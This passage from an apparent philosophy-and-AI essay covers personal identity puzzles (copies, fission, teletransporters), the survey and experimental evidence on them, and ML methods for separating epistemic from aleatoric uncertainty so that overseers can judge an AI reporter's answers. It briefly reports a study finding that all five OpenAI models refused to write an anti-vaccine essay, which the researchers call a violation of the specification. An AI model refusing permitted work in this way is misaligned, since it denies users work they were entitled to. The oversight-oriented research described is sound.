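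Sider limits his claim to the choice between bodily and psychological continuity. He says that the debate over fission continues, and that defenders of either rule can add the same extra conditions to deal with it. His argument therefore applies most directly to the machine that takes Ana apart and builds one copy, because the two rules conflict there without fission.

The copy in the room is a weaker example of an unsettled concept. The woman in Paris is Ana under the body rule, and also under any psychological view that requires the right kind of physical cause. The view that copied information preserves a person threatens this answer, but its defenders have to say what happens when the original and the copy both exist. Someone could accept Sider's argument and still agree with Parfit that the replica is somebody else.

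### What matters when identity is unsettled

Ana may care less about the word "Ana" than about whether she should be afraid. Parfit thinks she can answer this without deciding who is who.

Suppose surgeons plan to transplant Ana's left hemisphere and destroy the right one. On a psychological view, she will survive as Lefty. If they transplant both, Lefty will have the same brain tissue, memories, plans and relation to Ana as in the first case, but Righty will exist too. On the non-branching view, Ana will not survive because of this difference. Yet it gives her no obvious reason to ask the surgeons to destroy the right hemisphere. If she loses nothing important when they save it, identity was not what she had reason to want. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity with someone in the future, which usually, but not always, comes with identity.

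Ana might still prefer to have only one successor, because Lefty and Righty would both remember marrying her husband and would both expect to live in her flat. These problems are serious, but they affect how well the two lives would go, and people don't usually think a difficult marriage is as bad as death.

Lewis hoped to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters, but Parfit objected. Suppose Righty dies the day after the operation and Lefty lives for forty years. On Lewis's view, both women were present before the operation and shared the thought "I hope I live for many years". Righty's hope fails. But the stage that had the thought is linked by memory to Lefty, who does live for many years, so whether the hope is fulfilled depends on whether we judge by identity or by memory.

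The argument from fission helps less with the machine that takes Ana apart. It works because Lefty's relation to Ana is the same in both operations, but no similar comparison shows that a body made of new matter is as good as the old one. Parfit writes that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, but someone who accepts the body rule can agree with him about fission and still think the machine kills Ana.

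Williams's thought experiment makes the difficulty worse, because it changes people's fear along with their judgements about identity. Sider takes this as further evidence that ordinary thought favours neither rule. The change in fear also suggests that "what matters" may be as unsettled as identity when the rules conflict. Parfit could call the fear a mistake, but he would need a separate argument for that.

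### What philosophers believe

Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. These percentages can add up to more than 100% because some respondents endorsed more than one answer.

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 31.6% | 1,615 |
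| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.8% | 1,016 |

More philosophers support the psychological view than think a person survives the teletransporter, possibly because some supporters of the view don't think copying information is the right way to continue a mind. None of the three questions involves a second successor, so the survey doesn't show what philosophers think about fission or about Ana's copy.

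Respondents could also choose "no fact of the matter", which PhilPapers lists as a neutral answer beside "agnostic" and "too unclear to answer". The summary figures count all these answers as "other", together with those of people who endorsed several views. At most 32% therefore said there was no fact of the matter about personal identity, and at most 26% said so about the teletransporter, though the true shares may be much smaller. Most of these philosophers did not choose the answer Sider defends.

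### Testing Williams's reversal

Nichols and Bruno (2010) tested whether people who aren't philosophers react as Williams expected. *How Many of Us are There?*, which Nichols co-wrote with Tierney, Howard and others, summarises the results. When asked what a future person would need in order to be them, more than 70% of participants mentioned something psychological, such as memory or personality. More than 80% disagreed that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. But when other participants imagined an operation that permanently removed their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections, they overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain.

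Some of the differences were small. Participants who read a brain transplant story rated, on a scale from 0 to 9, whether the patient survived. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, the average was 5.95 when the patient's memories survived and 4.09 when they didn't. Both are close to the midpoint of 4.5. When Nichols and Bruno asked directly whether psychology or the body mattered more for survival, more people chose psychology, but the result was not statistically different from an even split.

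The same paper reports a larger retest. The researchers recruited 1,517 Americans online and kept the 733 who followed the instructions and passed comprehension checks. Each person read one of eight stories about either a brain transplant or an operation that erased the mind. The stories also varied in whether the operation succeeded and whether painful injections followed it. In all eight groups, most people said that they would survive or would feel the pain. The majority was smaller when doctors scanned the transplanted brain and found none of the patient's memories, beliefs or values than when the memories survived.

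A second round, which kept 1,109 of 2,311 participants, tested possible reasons for this. Some stories stated that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before the operation with the patient afterwards. Others gave the patient who woke up a new name, so participants could easily say a new person had appeared. Most participants still said they survived. In the stories with a new name, 62.5% of 392 participants said they were the person with that name.

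These results count against a simple reversal, in which people require memories in one story and ignore them in the other. They also cast doubt on Sider's fourth premise. The researchers suggest that people may believe in a bare soul that can survive without any particular memories or body, or use some other notion of survival that requires very little. If so, a third candidate fits what people say better than either rule.

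That candidate may not correspond to anything real. If there are no souls, people's concept of survival could be partly empty, like miasma, and someone would still have to choose either the body or the memories to replace it. The evidence for the third candidate is also uncertain, because the researchers excluded more than half of their recruits, and the rest may have assumed that a story addressed to "you" was about them throughout.

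### Different notions for different purposes

Tierney and colleagues think that people use at least two notions of personal identity and that the purpose of a question affects which one they use. They had participants read either that a person's core characteristics change a lot in early adulthood or that they stay much the same. In one experiment, 182 people then imagined being found out for cheating on an exam a week or a year ago. For cheating a year ago, those who had read about change thought they deserved less punishment than those who had read about stability did. The reading made no such difference for cheating a week ago.

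In the other experiment, 132 people imagined having a root canal in a week or in a year. Reading about change had no significant effect on how anxious they felt. This fits Williams's idea that people expect to feel future pain however much their minds change. But finding no significant effect in a fairly small sample is weak evidence, and the story described ordinary changes of character, which are far milder than losing every memory.

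If Tierney and colleagues are right, some questions about Ana are incomplete rather than unanswerable. Someone who asks of Ana's copy, "Is she the same person?" might want to know whether the copy deserves punishment for what Ana did, or whether Ana should expect to feel the copy's pain. An AI could ask which the speaker wants to know. This wouldn't help someone who had no particular purpose in mind, or who wanted to know whether Ana was still alive and wouldn't accept any other question in its place.

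### One person in two places

Most philosophers who write about fission assume that a person can't be in two places at once. *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (Weaver and Turri, 2018) tested whether other people agree. In one story from the first experiment, a man called Derek uses a teletransporter on Earth to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A figure steps out on each planet at the same moment, and Derek's house on Earth is empty. In a comparison story, a figure arrives only on Venus, while a delivery person visits his mother.

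Five more experiments varied the story. The table gives the results for people who read a version with two successors. The third column shows how many said that Derek himself did both things, such as hugging his wife and hugging his mother.

| Version | People | Derek did both | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| He visits his wife and his mother. | 50 | 70% | 56% |
| Surgeons put half of his brain into each of two new bodies. | 51 | 73% | 51% |
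| He fetches two children or two items of clothing. | 101 | 78% | 81% |
| The figures stay for a second, an hour or a week. | 154 | 80% | 77% |
| The figures gain or lose weight during a week. | 100 | 77% | 88% |
| A shorter story gives exact times. | 48 | 70% | 79% |

Only one of the 50 people in the first comparison group placed Derek on both planets, so the answers weren't the result of people agreeing to anything strange. How long the figures stayed apart made no significant difference, and neither did whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

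The support is weaker in the brain transplant story, which is the closest to Lefty and Righty. Only about half of participants placed Derek in both recovery rooms, and average agreement that his wife and mother were hugging the same person was not significantly above the midpoint. In the later experiments, Weaver and Turri also stopped asking where Derek was at the end and instead asked whether he was in each place at any point in the story. This change may have made it easier to say yes twice.

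It is also unclear what people meant by calling both figures "Derek". *ONE—BUT NOT THE SAME* warns that "same person" doesn't always express strict identity. We can say that an old man is a different person from the boy he was, while still talking about one man. People might similarly have meant that each figure has an equal claim to Derek's name and family.

If the participants did mean strict identity, they rejected the step in the fission argument that treats Lefty and Righty as two people. Their position is consistent if they accept that one person can be well in one room and ill in another. It would be harder to maintain if Lefty committed a crime while Righty was asleep, or if one of them died. Sider's own theory offers a less extreme interpretation. In his theory, the present Ana is a momentary stage, and "Ana will be in Rome" means that a suitably related later stage is in Rome. One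 stage can have two such successors, so Ana could be going to both Rome and Lyon without the two later women being identical.

None of this shows what people would say about Ana. Derek vanishes from Earth in all the teletransporter stories, so people never have to choose between a copy and an original who stayed at home. The woman in Paris has lived without interruption in the same body, and many people who would accept two equal Dereks might choose her over the copy.

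People in many countries seem to use more than one criterion to judge the identity of ordinary objects. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, David Rose, Edouard Machery and colleagues (2020) asked nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries, who spoke 18 languages, about a boat whose owner had replaced every plank and later built a second boat from the old ones. Both continuity of form and continuity of matter influenced people's answers. The researchers concluded that the puzzle is genuine but can have a solution, because people may give the two criteria different weights. This supports the idea of competing criteria, though a boat, unlike a person, has no memories or first-person perspective.

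### What disagreement can and cannot show

People can disagree about a question that has an answer. Sider points out that if cosmologists never agreed on whether the universe will collapse, nobody would conclude that there was no fact about it. He is similarly cautious about drawing that conclusion in ethics, where new examples and distinctions still change people's minds.

A question can also have an answer that the person asking cannot find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duplicating machine with two identical boxes. Someone steps into one, and a perfect duplicate appears in the other. Both people wake up with the same memories and see the same things, so neither can work out which of them is the original. The technicians who run the machine know, even if they refuse to tell.

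Agreement would not prove that people's answer is correct, either. Everyone in the community that confuses the two metals may call a lump of fool's gold "gold" and be wrong.

Weaver and Turri gave each participant only one story, and so did the researchers who retested Williams's experiment. Their results show how answers vary between groups, but not whether one person would keep changing her mind. A more direct test would be to give the same people all the relevant facts and both of Williams's descriptions, explain that they describe the same events, and ask again a few weeks later.

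If most of them settled on one rule, Sider's second premise would be doubtful. If they kept switching, or said that Ana survives in one sense and not in another, the premise would gain support, particularly if new examples didn't help them decide. Sider holds the premise only tentatively because philosophers may still find an example that does help. He doubts that they will, since the main puzzle cases and the reactions to them have changed little in hundreds of years.

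Even the best result of this kind would support only the claim that people's use of the word favours neither rule. It wouldn't show that Ana has no soul, or that her chair contains more than one candidate for being her.

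## Whether a detector can tell the two failures apart

Philosophers can study the concept of a person by arguing about cases, but engineers need a test they can run on an AI. A detector would determine whether a question has no trustworthy answer so far because the translation failed or because the concept is unsettled. The two failures should produce different results on at least four tests.

| Test | If the translation failed | If the concept is unsettled |
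|---|---|---|
| Collect more data or build a better map. | The problem goes away. | The problem remains until someone decides how to extend the concept. |
| Compare maps that engineers built independently. | As the maps improve, they converge on one answer. | Good maps may still split into groups that follow different rules. |
| Intervene on the state and see whether the map's reading keeps its causal role. | The reading stops following the thing it should track. | Several readings each keep following something real, but they disagree about the new case. |
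| Give people all the facts and ask them. | They agree on an answer. | They remain divided. |

### How each test can mislead

Engineers can eliminate the wrong "yes" for the wax figure by adding a heat sensor or by training a new map on examples that include wax figures. But watching more ordinary people would never settle whether the copy is Ana.

A question may have an answer even if more data doesn't settle it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how an AI could work out what a person values from the scores that person gives. They assume every outcome has a true value to the person, but show that the scores can leave that value ambiguous.

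Suppose the vault's owners have scored only plans in which the diamond stays safe and the alarm stays silent, and they gave each plan 10 points. If safety is worth *a* points and silence is worth *b*, the AI learns only that *a* + *b* = 10, and more plans of this kind would give it no new information. It can't work out the value of a plan in which the diamond is safe but the alarm rings, although the owners know exactly what they would think of it. One score for such a plan would determine *a*. In Lang and Forré's theory, the ambiguity disappears when the observations cover enough different combinations of features.

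The first test is therefore informative only if the new data include cases where the candidate answers differ. For Ana, those cases are copies, and someone would have to label them. A better map might also settle on one answer about the copy simply because it now applies the memory rule, which would remove the symptom without establishing a right answer.

Comparing independent maps has a similar weakness. If every team trains its map on the same photographs, all the maps may rely on face shape and identify the wax figure as Ana.

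Interventions can expose that mistake, but they don't show whether a better map would give an answer. Engineers could compare a map that tracks the copy's body with one that tracks its memories. In a simulation, erasing the copy's memories should change only the memory map's answer, and swapping the copy for the woman from Paris should change only the body map's answer. If both maps pass these tests and still disagree about the copy, the engineers have found two real things that usually go together, though not necessarily two serious candidates for what "Ana" means. They also have to limit which maps they allow, since an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm.

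Asking informed people comes closest to the definition of indeterminacy, but it requires a trustworthy description of the state. If the AI describes the wax figure as a living copy, people will debate whether a wax object is the same person as the original.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers have long drawn a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model hasn't learned and would shrink with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would not. One could read the first as a sign of failed translation and the second as a sign of indeterminacy.

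A common way to estimate them is to train several models separately and compare their answers. The group is called an ensemble. For a yes-or-no question, let pᵢ be the probability that model i gives to "yes", and let p̄ be the average over all n models. The uncertainty in a probability p is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The total uncertainty of the ensemble then splits into two parts:

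H(p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + I

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which researchers treat as aleatoric. The second part, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the models' predictions differ. Researchers treat it as epistemic because models that had all learned the truth would make the same predictions.

The table applies this to three ensembles of four models.

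| Probabilities of "yes" | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same average, but the standard diagnosis differs. In the first, every model gives the same uncertain prediction, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the second, every model gives a certain prediction and half of them must be wrong, so the uncertainty counts as epistemic and the engineers should collect more data.

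Now suppose the question is whether the copy is Ana. Two models have learned the memory rule and answer "yes" with certainty, and two have learned the body rule and answer "no" with certainty. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no question, which makes the disagreement look like a lack of knowledge even though no model is missing a fact about the copy. More photographs of ordinary people won't resolve the disagreement, because both rules fit all of those photographs. If more training happened to push all four models toward the memory rule, the mutual information would fall to zero, and an engineer would probably take this as proof that the data had supplied the missing knowledge.

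The last row is worse, because the detector gives the same reading for a correct answer, a shared mistake and a shared arbitrary choice. Four models that share the memory rule look certain about the copy, even if nothing in the concept favours that rule. Four models that share the face-shape rule look just as certain about the wax figure.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a more general limit. They compare the model's probabilities, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*, and define the two kinds of uncertainty like this:

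total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the aleatoric part. KL(p*‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to measure mismatches, is the epistemic part. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. If the true distribution is also even, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the true answer is always "yes", it is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the output can distinguish them.

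They also show that high mutual information doesn't guarantee ignorance. If each model is certain of a different answer and those answers are in fact equally likely, the ensemble's average matches the true distribution exactly.

Even a perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty wouldn't identify unsettled concepts, because this kind of uncertainty has many other sources. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to show who is in it, or a question may have several right answers, all of them clear. It also isn't obvious what p* would be for Ana's copy. It could be the share of people who say "yes", but that only describes people's answers, and half of those people could be mistaken.

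### Ambiguous and unfamiliar pictures

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a single model. They trained a network on handwritten digits, including many shapes that could be read as more than one digit, as a sloppy 4 can look like a 9. Then they showed it pictures of clothes, which it had never seen.

The network converts each picture into a list of numbers called features. After training, the method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each digit. For a new picture, it calculates the density of training pictures with similar features. A low density means the picture is unlike the training data. If the density is high, the method measures the entropy of the network's answer, which is high for an ambiguous digit and low for a clear one.

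A detector needs to measure both entropy and density. Entropy alone couldn't identify the clothes, because a network's prediction for a shirt could have low, high or intermediate entropy, and density alone didn't separate ambiguous digits from clear ones.

The method also depends on the network keeping different kinds of pictures apart in its internal representations. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that engineers encourage this by dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Mukhoti and colleagues tried two older network designs without this step, and both represented pictures of clothes among pictures of digits.

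They also ran a version of the first test, training the network on larger and larger shares of the data. Density rose while entropy stayed roughly the same, which is what should happen if density reflects missing data and entropy reflects real ambiguity.

In another experiment, two models chose which pictures a person should label next from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The model that chose by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled pictures. The model that chose by entropy peaked at about 50% because it learned little from labels for ambiguous digits.

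These are good results for borderline cases between familiar labels, but Ana's copy isn't one. Nothing like her appears in the training data, so the density would be low, and Mukhoti and colleagues say their measure of ambiguity is meaningful only for familiar inputs. The method would only flag the copy as unfamiliar, so it can't be used to examine the cases where competing extensions differ. It could also miss a failed translation. If the features record only faces, the wax figure will be classed as familiar, as the mirror-image dog would be by a map that checks only the shape of its organs.

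In later tests on harder pictures, the separation was much less reliable. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, rebuilt nineteen methods and compared them on photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions, so the researchers could use the ensemble formula to split each method's uncertainty into two estimates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the photographs in the same order. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous photographs were also rarer in training, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for a correlation of 0.45 at most.

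They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For the epistemic kind, they mixed normal photographs with distorted ones. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did worst, scoring 0.675, meaning it rated a random distorted photograph as more uncertain than a random normal one 67.5% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported about 0.98 for telling small pictures of everyday things from pictures of house numbers, which is probably a much easier task.

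Mucsányi and colleagues tested estimates of aleatoric uncertainty by comparing them with disagreement among the people who had labelled the photographs. For nearly all the methods, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46.

One possible way forward is to measure how far a photograph's features are from the training data. This method was the best at finding distorted photographs, and its scores did not correlate with human disagreement. When the researchers paired it with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. However, they had tuned the method on distortions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the distortions were stronger.

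The benchmark is about labels. Two people might label a photograph differently because it is blurred, because it shows two objects, or because the label is vague, and their disagreement doesn't show which reason applies.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues tested language models on questions with several correct answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. To estimate the true distribution of answers, they counted how often Wikipedia connects each answer with the subject of the question. The counts were 31, 32 and 25, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They built two sets of such questions, with 468 and 2,553 examples, and compared them with trivia questions that have one answer.

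They used six versions of three small open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and measured how well each estimate ranked questions by the model's true epistemic uncertainty. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers (468 questions) | Several right answers (2,553 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
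| Variation in the meaning of one model's answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The estimates worked well for trivia but were barely better than guessing for the other questions. On the most ambiguous ones, several were worse than guessing. Access to the model's internal activity didn't help much, though Tomov and colleagues haven't proved that it can't. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would match the frequencies in Wikipedia.

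The fire triangle is a settled concept, and anyone who knows the subject will accept both "heat" and "oxygen" as answers. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about indeterminate concepts, but it shows that common detectors fail at the easier problem of distinguishing a model that lacks the answer from one that has several.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found the same difficulty with ambiguous wording. Mutual information did very poorly at predicting which questions were ambiguous. One question could refer either to all 256 levels of a video game or to the 21 levels before the difficulty stops rising. For that question, a system that treated varied answers as a sign of error gave a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong. Adding a separate classifier for ambiguity improved the system's predictions, even when the system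 already had every uncertainty measure in the study.

The answers can also vary too little. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name a sport. A model that has learned about only one champion may give the same name every time, so the ambiguity doesn't show in its answers. The paper recommends measuring how many plausible interpretations a question has, without asking the model for answers. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) calculates how much each part of a question contributes to its ambiguity, and the totals closely match people's judgements of which questions are ambiguous.

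"Is Ana in the room?" isn't badly worded in this way, because everyone knows which Ana and which room the speaker means. But engineers could still use the idea of listing interpretations before looking at answers. The detector would then report a conflict over the copy, as in the supervaluationist procedure, even if all the models happened to follow the memory rule.

Another reason these methods have difficulty with failed translations is that a model looks certain if it makes the same mistake every time. *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language models, argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. The face-shape map would look certain about the wax figure because it would return "yes" every time.

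### Training a detector on human disagreement

If a model's answers don't contain enough information, the detector needs another source. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) used records of human disagreement. Its model first estimates four concepts (food, service, ambience and noise), then uses them to predict how positive a restaurant review is. The experiment is more relevant than most because the uncertainty is about concepts and not just the final label.

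Five small components estimate each concept, and the variance among their estimates is the epistemic signal. A separate output, trained on how often the review's readers had marked the concept as "unknown", predicts ambiguity. On new reviews, the best versions of this output had a correlation of 0.785 with the rate of "unknown" labels. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.356, so disagreement among the five components could not replace the human labels. The epistemic signal correlated more weakly with the model's mistakes, at about 0.3 or less on these reviews.

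"Unknown" probably doesn't mean that a concept is unsettled. Readers marked the noise level as unknown about 75% of the time and the food 25% of the time, probably because reviewers often mention food and seldom mention noise. Someone could still have visited the restaurant and found out whether it was loud or quiet, so in these cases the detector found missing facts.

The same model did worse where people probably disagree about the concepts themselves. The correlation between its ambiguity signal and people's disagreement was at most 0.463 for whether posts were hateful and 0.198 for which emotion a comment expressed.

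A follow-up by Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, got much better results. They used separate parts of the network for the two signals, training the epistemic signal on the model's errors and the aleatoric signal on human disagreement or other evidence of ambiguity. The correlation between the two signals was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. The aleatoric signal had a correlation of 0.68 with human disagreement for both hateful posts and emotions. Its correlations on the two sets of questions from Tomov and colleagues were 0.42 and 0.45.

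This success is partly by design, because the training penalised any correlation between the signals. Without the penalty, their correlation on restaurant reviews was still low, between 0.12 and 0.23. But the ambiguity signal also became much less accurate on those reviews, where its correlation with human disagreement fell from 0.74 to about 0.35, and the researchers acknowledge that it failed on emotions.

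They also increased the training data from a quarter of the reviews to all of them. The accuracy of the ambiguity signal hardly changed, while a measure of the training signal for epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.687 to 0.646. They take this as a sign that the epistemic uncertainty is reducible, but a 6% drop in an indirect measure is weak evidence.

Both studies make it plausible that a detector can learn to predict human disagreement from examples of similar disagreements. Engineers can collect those examples today for many words, such as "hateful", but nobody has judgements about real copies of people. Engineers could use answers to thought experiments instead, but the detector would then have to generalise from restaurant reviews or philosophy puzzles to whatever an advanced AI encounters.

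### Disagreement among models about written rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement among models to look for problems in a model specification, a document that sets out how a company's AI models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and being honest about costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

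The researchers then checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification, using the majority verdict of three language models as judges. All five models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. The researchers argue that when five different answers all fail, the cause is often the specification. In one case, a rule to assume good intentions conflicted with a safety rule, so no answer could satisfy both.

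This makes disagreement useful for deciding which passages people should read first, but it isn't a diagnosis. In about 90% of the high-disagreement cases, at least one of the five models did not fail. Sometimes their answers differed because the rules allowed several good answers. For example, when a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and all the answers passed.

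The judges' disagreements are more relevant to concepts. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from carelessness. In one, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the AI supplied a long list of other topics, all genuine science. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate.

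"Factual" could mean that an answer contains nothing false, or that it also leaves out nothing important. These standards give the same result for most questions but not for this one, so this looks like a real case of competing extensions. Alternatively, the document may have a gap that OpenAI could close with another sentence. The judges were supposed to apply OpenAI's rules, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the everyday concept of a factual answer is unsettled.

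Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that disagreement between models could not reveal. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers think this violated the specification's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Whether or not they are right, the models' agreement showed only that they had learned the same behaviour. Likewise, if five models all applied the memory rule to Ana's copy, their agreement would show only that they had all learned to apply it that way.

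### When people lack a concept

A detector might also find a problem that is neither a failed translation nor an unsettled concept. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects that moving closer to one pole always means moving away from the other, but on a round Earth, a diver gets closer to both. The two concepts still apply, and both distances have definite values. The traveller lacks a third concept, depth, which is needed to make sense of the relation between them.

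The researchers call this frustration, a term from physics. Their test compares the directions that represent two human concepts inside a model with a third direction that a program found without human labels. Each pair of directions has a similarity, which can be positive or negative. Let Z be the similarity between the two human concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the third direction. The three are frustrated if

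sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For the traveller, Z is negative because the two distances normally move in opposite directions. Greater depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are both negative and their product is positive. The signs don't match, which suggests that the human list of concepts is incomplete.

The similarities have to be weighted by how much each direction matters for the model's task. In 50 simulations of a round and a flat Earth, the weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054). With an ordinary geometric comparison, the difference was not significant (p = 0.118).

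They also tried two real tasks. In one, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Its human concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the sentiment's intensity. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the two original concepts.

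The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The p-value was 0.0488 for each task, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also chose sets of three concepts that they already knew to be frustrated, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a missing concept nobody had thought of.

The test could still be useful in Ana's case. Suppose an AI watches a city in which a few people have copies, and its human concepts are "has Ana's body" and "has Ana's memories". These usually go together, so their similarity is positive. The AI may also have a variable for whether a machine built the person. Among the people it sees, that variable correlates positively with having Ana's memories and negatively with having her body, so the product of the three similarities is negative and the three are frustrated. The engineers would learn that copying separates two concepts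 that usually go together, and they would know which cases to ask people about. The test wouldn't show which concept "Ana" refers to, or whether it refers to either.

### How to ask people who know the facts

All of these methods depend on human judgements, and the way researchers collect those judgements can hide indeterminacy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines language models that grade other models' work. It calls a rating task indeterminate if more than one rating is correct, which can happen because the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into a single "gold" label and pick the judge that matches it best. In the paper's experiments, the judge chosen using common methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed several correct ratings.

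The same problem would affect a survey about Ana's copy. Suppose 100 people read a full and accurate account of what happened, must answer "yes" or "no", and split evenly. They may form two camps, each convinced the other is wrong, or they may all think either answer is acceptable and choose more or less at random. The survey would show the same even split in both cases, just as the ensembles in the first two rows of the table had the same average.

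Letting people mark every answer they consider acceptable would be better. If nearly everyone marks both, that is fairly direct evidence that their concept leaves the case open. If people instead split into two firm camps, the result is harder to interpret, because one camp may be right. The researchers could ask each camp what would change its mind. If people switch sides when they hear that the machine copied only half of Ana's memories, the original account left out something they needed, and the even split was not evidence that their concept is unsettled.

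## Whether the difference should change what is done

A detector that could tell a failed translation from an unsettled concept would be useful only if people acted differently in the two cases, and sometimes they wouldn't. For example, if the vault's owners accept a plan only on a clear "yes" that they have good reason to trust, they will reject both a plan that hides the diamond behind machinery the reporter can't interpret and a plan that takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it.

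This policy is simple, and it doesn't depend on a detector that may be unreliable. It also fits the proposal by Christiano and colleagues to reject plans that make it ambiguous whether people are alive and well. But it works only where refusing does little harm. A doctor who declines to say whether a patient on a ventilator is dead still has to leave the machine on or switch it off.

The policy also requires the owners to know which "yes" answers they can trust, so they need to know why earlier answers went wrong. Suppose a heat sensor contradicts the AI's "yes" about the wax figure, and the operators refuse to act on that answer. If the map relies on face shape, every "yes" it gave while the figure was in the building is now in doubt, and so is the next one. Now suppose the operators refuse to act because nobody has settled whether a copy counts as Ana. Last year's answers are unaffected,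 because there were no copies then. Operators who log only "refused" in both cases have no reason to recheck anything, so they will keep trusting a map that doesn't distinguish a woman from a wax figure.

### Matching the response to the cause

An unclear question or a missing fact can also leave people without a trustworthy answer, and each cause calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | Useful response | The map's other answers |
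|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing. | The cameras in the room are off. | Open the door and look. | They stand. |
| The question is unclear. | Two women in the building are called Ana. | Ask the speaker which one. | They stand. |
| The translation failed. | The map takes a wax figure for Ana. | Repair the map and recheck answers that relied on the same feature. | Some are in doubt. |
| The concept is unsettled. | A machine has copied Ana. | Report the facts and let people decide, or ask a question that has an answer. | They stand. |

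Asking the speaker is often the wrong remedy. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions that make a clarifying question worthwhile: the direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the clarifying question, the model can't get the right answer without that reply, and the model knows the facts needed to answer the clarified question. In the paper's experiments, the direct answer often would have been wrong, but the models often lacked the facts to answer even the clarified question. Similarly, explaining what the speaker means by "Ana" won't help a map that recognises only faces.

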